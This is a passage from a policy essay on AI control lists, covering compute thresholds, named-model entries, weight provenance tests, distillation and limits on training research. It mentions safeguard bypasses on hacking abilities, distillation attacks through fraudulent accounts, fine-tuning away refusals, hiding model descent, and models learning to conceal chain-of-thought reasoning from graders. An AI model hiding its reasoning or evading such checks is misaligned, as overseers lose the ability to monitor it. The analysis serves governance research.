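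The second part of the objection is that a more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous. Cohere argues that the danger also depends on the data a model learned from, the setting in which people use it, and the work its developer put into safety. It contrasts compute limits with medical thresholds for low birth weight, which have a direct and well-documented connection to harm. The US order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general one. Its drafters evidently thought that even a small model could be dangerous in some fields.

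Heim and Koessler want to use compute only to select models for testing. They call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds misguided, because regulators can use both. This is a good answer to the complaint that a compute limit covers harmless models, since testing can correct that mistake.

Calling the compute limit a first filter is a poor answer to the complaint that it misses dangerous models, because a model below the limit never reaches the test meant to correct the filter's mistakes. A filter needn't measure danger, but it must miss very few dangerous models, and efficiency gains, reinforcement learning and inference-time compute all increase the number it misses. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest where the limit is the only way onto the list. If an authority can also add models below the limit, as the European Commission can, a fixed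 number does less damage.

Companies have mostly used efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to cut costs. Erben and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect that new abilities will keep appearing first in expensive training runs. This counts in the filter's favour, though Hooker's critics and supporters both tend to overlook it. A compute limit can identify the developers likely to reach a new ability first, even if it reveals little about who will have that ability two years later.

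### Two reasons to move the line, in opposite directions

Suppose an annex sets a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and the parties agree to keep it up to date. To mark a constant level of ability, they would have to lower the limit as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, the limit would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. To cover the same number of leading models, they would have to raise the limit as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues put that growth at a factor of four to five a year, which would bring the limit to between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years, at least 144 times the limit based on ability.

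Leaving the threshold unchanged also has a drawback, because it is likely to cover many more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with large uncertainty. Projections by Erben and colleagues for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵. In July 2024, Cohere complained that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds. That year Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which used almost four times the compute of the EU's threshold.

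Lowering the limit would increase the workload further, because it would cover new models and also many old ones that people have used for years without serious harm. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators might then need to add a condition about when a model was developed, which would complicate the entry. They regard a lower limit as a last resort, and would rather use other rules for abilities that need less compute than before. Epoch AI expects the abilities of the leading models to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer. A limit that was repeatedly lowered to cover the same ability would therefore soon reach developers whom no inspectorate could keep track of.

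Society may also adapt to an ability. If software makers use AI to repair flaws before attackers find them, a hacking skill that was alarming one year may be tolerable three years later, which would justify a higher limit. However, someone has to show that the defences have improved, and the growing number of models on the list is not evidence that they have.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than every model above a fixed level of ability. They advise the EU to raise its limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the current limit covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The authority would review the limit twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and what is known about efficiency. Because the compute used in training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, the authority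 would have to allow for it roughly doubling between reviews.

Together, the two studies suggest that the new limit might be short-lived. If 81 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, the limit will cover at least four times as many models as Erben and colleagues want. The twice-yearly reviews would therefore matter more than changing the limit now.

One alternative is to set the limit at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. This would need no negotiation, but in recent years it could have left out most of the best models. If the largest run had grown to 56 times GPT-4's compute, the limit would have risen to 5.6 times GPT-4's compute, and most of the best models used less than three times. Erben and colleagues also note that a company could influence the limit by disclosing or withholding information about its largest run.

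They tentatively prefer a permanent expert body that watches the trends continuously instead of meeting for periodic reviews. They would have it publish the likely range of future limits, so that a developer doesn't find out halfway through a run of two to six months that the rules have changed. For an international annex, such a body could calculate the limit, but the members would have to decide whether it is meant to mark the frontier or a level of ability. If they haven't agreed on that, they will reopen the argument each time someone proposes changing the number.

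### The EU's limit so far

The EU has had both a simple procedure for changing its compute limit and pressure to use it. The European Commission can change the limit by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that amends parts of a law without reopening the whole. In a set of questions and answers, the Commission explained that it could adjust the limit or add further thresholds so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models. Keeping that focus would normally mean raising the limit as the frontier advances.

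Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher limit to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) then reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the limit.

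The first substantive amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the rules for general-purpose models continued to apply as planned. Ansari, writing in September 2026, still lists 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in force. The threshold therefore appears unchanged since legislators settled on it in 2023. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 27 in three years.

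The Commission can start the procedure itself, so the delay isn't due to a rival state's veto, as it can be in some export control regimes. Officials have reasons to wait, because a higher limit would free some companies from obligations and might exempt models that later turn out to matter. An international body would hesitate for the same reasons, with more governments involved.

### What happened to limits on computer speed

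US export controls on computers are an example of repeated updating. In the 1990s, the government classified computers by their theoretical speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 required exporters to notify the government before they shipped a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to certain countries, including China and Russia. Ordinary processors soon approached that speed. Successive administrations raised the limit several times, and by 2002 it stood at 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times as high.

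In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the measure itself with adjusted peak performance, which counts floating-point operations. It gives vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, three times the weight of other processors. So even a limit whose value has been updated several times can need a new unit when the technology changes. An AI annex would have the same problem if inference or reinforcement learning made a single total of training operations uninformative.

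However, the parties to an AI agreement might be unable to raise their threshold the way governments raised the one for computers. Governments could do that because they had largely given up on keeping older fast computers from foreign buyers. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could help someone build a biological weapon, raising the limit to 10²⁶ would take the model off the list without making it any less useful to that person.

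### How long a compute ban could keep working

Falling compute requirements weaken a prohibition most, because a developer who stays below the limit is free to build the model. *The Closing Window* examines a regime in which states ban training above a certain amount of compute, gather large groups of chips in monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the ban ineffective. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the limit works only if training a dangerous model requires a large, monitored cluster and any model trained below the limit is safe.

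Distributed training threatens the first condition, and efficiency gains threaten both. As efficiency improves, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor smaller clusters. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

He gives no date for this, and says that nobody currently knows how to identify the point of no return in advance. The timing depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, as a rough calculation shows. One H100, a data-centre chip more powerful than most consumer ones, performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year at 40% utilisation. If efficiency improved threefold every year, that single chip could, in about six years, produce with a year's computation an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. If it improved sixteenfold every year, the wait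 would be less than two and a half years. The real times could be much longer, because the chip has limited memory and efficiency gains may not carry over to small runs. The calculation also doesn't show that today's 10²⁵ FLOP models are catastrophically dangerous.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because they may get no clear warning and could not undo many of the changes he describes. He classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but the subversion of chip monitoring as reversible. The risk of an irreversible change is a strong argument for cheap preparations, such as tracking chips, that keep a later ban possible. It is a weaker argument for an immediate ban, because it is hard to set a limit without knowing how much compute is dangerous.

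The compute limit also has to take effect before anyone trains the model it is meant to prevent. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines. According to Barnett, how to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted is an unsolved problem. Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training can still slow its successors, but inspectors would have to focus on the copies and any chips that could run them.

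## Specific models and their weights: when a changed model is still the listed one

A control list can also name one particular model, much as the chemical schedules name ricin. Because the authority has already judged the model dangerous, nobody has to calculate its training compute or repeat a capability test to know that the entry applies. The EU's AI Act provides for a public list of named models, and the United States used such a control in June 2026.

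According to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even its own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, and Mythos stayed limited to approved US institutions.

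The letter worked quickly because it concerned one company's current products. An annex has to last for years, during which developers will retrain, compress, combine and rename their models. Its drafters need a rule for deciding when a changed model is still the listed one.

A model's name alone doesn't establish which versions a list entry covers. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Suppose an entry named only Mythos 5.1. If the safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers, both products run on the same weights, and anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos's. If Anthropic added some safeguards through further training, the products have slightly different weights with a common origin. In either case, a duty to keep the weights secure should cover both products,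 though limits on who may use the model could reasonably be stricter for Mythos.

### File, descent and behaviour

Drafters could identify a listed model by its exact file. Inspectors would calculate a fingerprint from the weights and compare it with the one in the annex. Drafters could also define the model by descent, so that the entry covers any model developed from the listed weights, or by behaviour, so that it covers any model that acts sufficiently like the listed one.

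| Model to classify | Exact file | Descent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with one number changed | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Compressed copy | Not covered | Covered | Covered, unless compression badly damages it |
| Fine-tuned copy | Not covered | Covered | Depends on the abilities tested |
| Merger of a listed and an unlisted model | Not covered | Depends on the share required | Uncertain |
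| New model trained on the listed model's answers | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it learned enough |
| Unrelated model of similar ability | Not covered | Not covered | May be covered by mistake |

Changing one number out of hundreds of billions makes no practical difference to a model, but it produces a completely different fingerprint. Identifying a model by its exact files therefore helps to check that inspectors tested the right copy, but it won't stop anyone who wants to evade a ban. Quantisation, a common compression method, also changes the fingerprint. It stores each weight with fewer digits, which changes nearly every stored number, although the model still does much the same things. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 200 at 4 bits.

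Descent handles both of these cases well, but merged models are harder. A developer can average the weights of two models that share an ancestor, in any proportion. If a listed model contributes 5% and an unlisted one 95%, the drafters have to decide whether the result counts as listed. They could easily set a minimum share of, say, 20%, but nobody knows how much of a dangerous ability a given share of the weights carries over.

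A rule based on descent can also cover too much. According to National Law Review, Alibaba's Qwen family is the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An entry that named a Qwen model and all its descendants could cover thousands of small projects, including some whose developers had trained away most of the original's abilities.

A behavioural rule could release those projects, and it is the only one of the three that can cover a distilled successor. It could also cover a competitor's model that is equally good at the same things. That may be fine for a dangerous ability, but the entry would then be a capability entry, with all the testing problems that involves, and the named model would only set the threshold.

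### Measuring how far a model has changed

The point at which an altered model becomes a different model is partly a matter of choice. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) state in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that there is no objective and meaningful dividing line. They compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Their study, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, offers ways to measure how much a model's behaviour has changed and leaves policymakers to set the thresholds.

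They were working on the AI Act, which places new duties on whoever modifies a model if the result counts as new. A list of named models creates the opposite incentive, because a model that counts as new is no longer on the list. Developers would try to minimise the measured change under the AI Act and exaggerate it under the list, so a measure that works for one may be easy to manipulate for the other.

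Their direct approach is to test the original and altered models and compare the results. One version gives each model a level in each of four broad cognitive areas and adds up the differences. For example, a listed model might have levels of 3, 3, 4 and 4. A specialist fine-tune might have levels of 3, 3, 4 and 5.2, and an all-round improvement might have levels of 3.4, 3.4, 4.4 and 4.4.

| | Sum of the differences | Largest single difference |
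|---|---|---|
| Specialist fine-tune | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All-round improvement | 1.6 | 0.4 |

If the threshold is 1.5 on the sum of the differences, only the all-round improvement counts as a new model, but if it is 1 on the largest difference, only the specialist does. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum, partly because the sums for successive changes in the same direction add up to the sum for the total change. This helps only if inspectors compare each version with the listed original. If they compared it with the previous version, a developer could make ten changes of 0.2 each in the same direction and never reach the threshold.

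The other version of the direct approach compares answers to individual questions. Two models with the same average score can still get different questions wrong, so the method measures how often they choose the same option and corrects for chance. Suppose both models answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, the similarity score is:

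(0.900 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. The full method, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the broad profile for the AI Act because general-purpose models do so many things. They concede that it would miss a model that improved at only a few specific tasks. This is a serious gap for a control list, because those tasks may be the ones its drafters fear. Comparing answers to virology or hacking questions would be more sensitive, but the result would depend heavily on which questions the inspectors chose. Neither measure covers changes in a model's tendencies, such as the loss of its refusals, which may leave its abilities the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the measurement of such changes to future work.

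The study's indirect approach takes fewer resources. It estimates the change in behaviour from how much compute, money or data the developer used to alter the model, or from how strongly the developer compressed it. These figures are of little use until they are calibrated. The study proposes, for example, compressing several open models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measuring how far each version's abilities shift, but it reports no results. It also warns that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so low compute use may be poor evidence that the safeguards are still in place.

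### A third of the original compute

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines measure changes to a model indirectly, by training compute. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model.

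Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the limit for anyone modifying it is about 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about as much as 1,000 H100 chips can do in a year at 40% utilisation.

A dangerous modification could be far smaller. Fine-tuning Llama on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about two weeks. Suppose a company used the same amount of compute to remove the model's refusals and train it on laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses. It would have used 1/25,000 of the limit, so it would not become the provider of a new model or have such a provider's duties under the AI Act.

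The same rule would work differently on a list of named models. If Llama stayed listed until somebody had changed it by more than a third, the list would still cover the dangerous fine-tune, as the drafters would want. But a developer could take the model off the list by training it for another 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would probably make it more capable. A compute fraction therefore works poorly both for listed models and for unlisted models that become dangerous through a small change. An annex should instead cover every descendant of a listed model, however much it has been changed, and apply a capability test to the unlisted ones.

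### Testing whether one model descends from another

A rule based on descent works only if inspectors can detect descent when the developer denies it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that doesn't require access to the weights. It sends the same prompts to the suspected parent and the suspected derivative, then checks whether their answers resemble each other more than the answers of unrelated models do. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90% of the derivatives, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives.

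Those error rates would justify opening an investigation but not imposing a penalty. The models had at most 4 billion weights, about a hundredth of Llama 3.1 405B's. The share of flagged models that are derivatives also depends on how common derivatives are. Suppose an inspector screens 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from the listed one, with a test that finds 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would flag 85 derivatives and 99 unrelated models.

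Inspectors who can examine the weights do better. Finished weights keep traces of the random numbers that training started from. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used these traces to compare all 210 pairs among 21 open models, and correctly identified every related pair. A developer who wanted to hide that a model was derived from another could shuffle its internal units, which changes the file without changing any answer. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to withstand this, and it could also locate the parts of a model that came from another one. But they worked with open models, whose weights anyone can download. A government that suspected a rival of using stolen weights would first need access to the rival's model, perhaps through the kind of protected chip proposed for capability tests.

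The listed model's developer could help provide a different kind of evidence, which requires a record of the order in which the model saw its training text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that a model tends to remember the text it saw late in training slightly better than the text it saw early. If a suspect model's memory follows the listed model's training order, it probably descends from that model. In a trial with more than 40 fine-tuned models, the match was too close to be a coincidence in all but six. The developer could deposit the record with the inspectorate when its model is listed.

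All three kinds of test check mainly for inherited weights. A distilled model can start from random weights, so a test would correctly find no common starting point but still miss the copied ability.

### Entry 4E091, clause by clause

The most detailed legal text on listing weights is 4E091, a US export control entry. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, created the entry. It controlled weights based on training compute and didn't name any models.

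The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless an exemption applied. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and the bureau would by default refuse applications except those for 18 allied countries and territories. Companies based in those places or in the United States could use a licence exception if they met security conditions. The entry also covered foreign-made weights if their developers had trained them on chips subject to US controls. The bureau set the threshold at 10²⁶ because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. It called compute a reasonable proxy for performance and promised to consider better measures.

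**Later training.** Fine-tuning counted towards the total number of training operations, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would reach the 10²⁶ threshold after another 10²⁴. Collecting and selecting training data didn't count. For foreign-made models, a note specified that a listed model stayed listed after fine-tuning or quantisation, so the modified model's status depended on the model it came from.

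The entry had a special rule for cases where more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by another model. The developer then had to add the operations that produced the data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train that model. Splitting the work among several unpublished models didn't avoid the rule, but the developer had to count the training of only the largest.

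The results could be strange. For example, a closed teacher model with 400 billion weights might be unlisted because it was trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer could then train a student with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text generated by the teacher.

| What the developers publish | What counts towards the student's total | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Training the student, writing the text and training the teacher | 1.07 × 10²⁶ |
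| The teacher's weights | Training the student and writing the text | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| The text | Training the student | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |

If the developers publish nothing, the small student is listed but its larger teacher isn't. Publishing the text would cut the student's total by a factor of 25.

The entry didn't apply to weights that anyone could obtain freely. The bureau knew of no open model above 10²⁶ operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the moment. As examples of who benefits, it mentioned small groups that research safety and companies that build translation software on open models. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad but not to publish them.

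A company could also train a published model further without a licence, using up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or 25% of "the training operations defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The bureau's explanation of the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵. The percentage is unclear too, because the entry has two notes numbered 2. One defines what counts as an operation, which suggests 25% of the operations used to train the derived model. The other sets the number of operations needed to match the best published model, which suggests 25% of that number.

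Suppose a published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more efficient methods could now match it with 1.2 × 10²⁶, and a company trains it for another 5 × 10²⁵. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the company needs a licence. If the percentage refers to the model's own total of 3.5 × 10²⁶, the company may add almost 9 × 10²⁵ operations and doesn't need one. If it refers to the number needed to match the model, the limit is 3 × 10²⁵ and the company does need one.

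A closed model was exempt if training it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on common benchmarks using the most efficient published methods. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would be exempt. The threshold was not supposed to fall as methods improved, so that companies could plan ahead. They could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the bureau to decide.

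The bureau reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a closed model when a better one is free. This floor is a sensible way to keep an entry from covering ordinary models, and it needs no vote. But the comparison uses general benchmarks, so a closed model with a rare biological skill could leave the list because an open model was better at mathematics and programming. The floor also depends on an experiment that nobody will run, since matching the best open model from scratch could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In an international agreement, a single developer could raise the floor for everyone by publishing a strong model, even if the developer's country had never joined.

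The entry was never tested in practice. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Congress's audit agency decided that this announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress, and the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the original rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then formally rescinded it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the change took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed both 4E091 and the clause on foreign-made weights. The new rule focuses on chips and remote access to them. The withdrawal followed a change of government, so it is weak evidence of whether the entry would have worked.

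### Copying a model without its weights

Entry 4E091 placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, because the bureau wanted foreign customers to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. But a customer who can ask a model questions can also distil it by training another model on its answers.

Anthropic described this happening in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, which it said had switched much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Anthropic competes with these companies and didn't establish how much their models gained, but the number of exchanges suggests a systematic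 effort.

Even the rule on synthetic data in 4E091 would probably have missed it. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens. That is about a thousandth of Llama 3.1 405B's training text, and the rule applied only above a tenth of the training operations. A developer that secretly distils a competitor's closed model also doesn't know how much compute went into that model, so it couldn't report the correct total.

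Among the leading models, a suspect model making the same unusual mistakes as the listed one would be weak evidence of copying. Goel and colleagues, who devised the CAPA measure in 2025, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even when different companies built them.

It would be easier to put a duty on the company that runs the listed model. Rules could require it to identify its customers, limit bulk use and report suspicious patterns, and inspectors could check its records. The June letter to Anthropic went much further by treating access to a model as an export. Mondaq notes that the letter contradicted three earlier opinions from the bureau on remote access to software, and that one of Anthropic's customers has challenged it in court.

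### After the weights are out

Anthropic could switch off Mythos and Fable because it controlled access to them, but no letter could have withdrawn a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued for strict licensing partly because people can copy weights with basic computer equipment, and if weights leak even once, it is hard to stop them from spreading. When a state destroys a stock of nerve agent under inspection, it reduces the amount in the world, whereas deleting one copy of a published model does little to limit access because other copies remain.

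Listing a published model can still have some effect. Members could ban cloud companies from hosting it and large firms from building products on it, which would make it less convenient to use. They could also require developers to report further training. These rules would restrain companies that have something to lose, but not a small group with its own chips, which may be the user the drafters most want to stop.

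Listing only closed models would not delay the spread of their abilities for long. National Law Review reports that US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be comparable overall to an American model about six months older. In May, the evaluators had judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the leading models. If the gap stays that size, the general abilities of a newly listed closed model will be freely available within a year, though specialised skills might take longer.

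Drafters who want a named-model entry to last would therefore have to forbid the developer of a listed model to publish its weights, which 4E091 did not do. The ban would have to apply before release and to every country with a leading developer. Outside researchers would lose the chance to examine the model and build defences against it, though some of that work could continue if the developer gave approved researchers supervised access. Small companies that adapt open models for their own products would have to use less capable ones.

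## Training methods: listing techniques and research

A developer barred from publishing a model's weights can still publish how it trained the model, and anyone with those instructions and enough chips could train a similar one. An entry that names a training method is meant to control this knowledge, or at least what people do with it.

An entry for a training technique could restrict training models with it, running experiments to see whether it works, or publishing how to do it. Using a technique on a large model takes many chips and leaves code and logs that inspectors can read. Research may need very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding by Barnett that developers worked out around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. At 40% utilisation,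 eight of these chips perform that many operations in under four days. Publication is the easiest of the three to observe, but nobody can withdraw a paper that thousands of people have read.

### Why a compute limit needs a limit on methods

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence. It would restrict research as well as computation, because better methods make a compute limit less effective. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

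They worry more about sudden jumps in efficiency than about the steady gain of roughly threefold a year. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would get little warning of another such jump. Researchers might also find a way to build AI without deep learning, and that method would probably need far less compute.

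The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, partly because a cluster that small would need about two years to do the prohibited amount of training. If a new method cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks.

### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft agreement covers research that would "materially advance toward" artificial superintelligence or undermine inspection. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The article names four kinds of restricted research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that escape monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs.

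A research division of the agreement's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Listing these forms of help separately covers a case the agreement might otherwise miss, in which a company in one country employs a researcher in a second to run chips in a third.

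The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came earlier, and its *Article VIII* is much broader.

| Subject | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| General training methods | Any improvement in capabilities or efficiency | Improvements that would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce compute |
| Scattered training | All distributed or decentralised methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that developers designed to evade the compute limits |
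| AI other than machine learning | All research | Only research that meets the article's general test of danger |
| Chips | Advances in fabrication and design | The same |
| Applied research | No exemption | Expressly permitted and encouraged |

The new wording would exempt a great deal of harmless work, but it is harder to apply. If a researcher found a way to cut training compute by 30%, the earlier draft would clearly cover it. Under the later one, two competent experts could disagree about whether 30% is dramatic, and five such improvements in succession would cut the compute needed almost sixfold. The drafters' commentary doesn't resolve this ambiguity. In it, they explain that the prohibition would need to cover *all* research that might make AI more efficient to train, which is closer to the earlier draft.

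The exemption for applied research covers work in fields such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. That condition can be impossible to judge at the time. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translation. An official reading the paper that year might well have classed it as applied research.

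To govern the use of techniques, Scher and colleagues propose a separate list of permitted methods, the AI Technique Whitelist. A developer planning a training run large enough to need approval would first submit its code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would check on site that the code used only listed techniques, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body would also agree in advance on small changes the developer could make along the way.

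A list of permitted training methods excludes any new technique until the authorities approve it, so an outdated list obstructs useful work. An outdated list of prohibited methods lets dangerous work through instead, because it doesn't cover a new technique until the authorities notice it. The drafters of a permitted list would still have to decide how finely to divide techniques. A list that permitted "gradient descent", the standard way of adjusting a model's weights, would allow almost anything, while one that permitted only particular formulas would require a decision on every minor change.

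The boundary of restricted research could move far faster than the simplified procedure for chemicals allows. The technical body's director-general could change it immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would last 30 days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from an executive council on which the United States and China would each have a veto.

### Four techniques to classify

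Reinforcement learning for reasoning needs a program that scores the model's attempts. An expert with the training code could usually find this program and conclude that the run uses the technique. But a developer can get nearly the same result without anything that looks like reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, each answer contributes this much to the change in the weights:

Contribution = step size × score × the direction that makes the answer more likely

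Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets three answers right. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the five wrong answers contribute nothing to training. The developer could instead save the three correct answers in a file and fine-tune the model on them in the ordinary way, which would push the weights in the same direction. More advanced versions of score-based training also push the weights away from poor answers, so the match isn't always exact.

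An entry would therefore have to cover any training on a model's own selected answers, whatever the developer called it. A neutral expert could apply that wording, but it would also cover much of the training that makes models safer. Developers use the same technique to reward a model for following its instructions and for finding flaws in software, changing only the tasks and the scores.

"Distributed training" is too broad a term to list, because every large model trains on many chips at once. The draft agreement's definition of a cluster is a better starting point. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same task. With network records, an expert could apply this definition to a training run. Article VIII's test for research is harder to apply, because the expert would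 have to predict whether a method could enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities. A method that lets chips exchange updates less often might help a secret project, but it might equally help a company that wants to use cheaper cables, or hospitals that want to train a shared diagnostic model without pooling their patients' records. The earlier draft would have restricted the research in all three cases.

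AI systems that improve their successors don't rely on any one technique. A model might write training code, suggest experiments, produce practice problems or grade answers. Inspectors could often trace these contributions in a developer's logs, but a control list entry that included any such help would cover a large part of current AI development. An entry that applied only above a certain share of the work would need a way to measure that share, and counting lines of code, hours saved or important decisions could give different results. Some of this work also makes training safer. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's guidelines for safe training call for AI agents to find and repair flawed training tasks.

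Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set threshold on tests of AI research. Both rules would make it harder to build a model that can improve its successors. They restrict data and capability, so training methods are probably the wrong thing to control in this case.

The last case is reasoning that a model doesn't express in readable text. Today's models usually reason by writing, one word or piece of a word at a time. A developer could instead design a model that feeds the numbers from one round of calculation into the next without turning them into words. This might make the model more capable, because a word carries much less information than the thousands of numbers behind it, but a person or program monitoring the model could no longer read its reasoning.

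An expert who could inspect the model's code should be able to tell whether it works this way. Every model does some calculation between words, so the entry would need to set a limit. For example, a model with 100 layers normally takes at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes the next word. If it went through all its layers 50 times first, it would take 5,000. This is the easiest of the four cases to define, as long as the entry concerns the model's design. Inspecting the design would not reveal whether a model that writes its reasoning in plain English has left out what actually led to its answer.

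### What two companies managed to delimit

Developers can unintentionally teach a model to conceal its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader, often another AI model, scores the model's work. If the grader reads the chain of thought (the text in which the model works through a problem) and lowers the score for suspicious ideas, the model may learn to leave those ideas out. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep the chain of thought out of the scoring.

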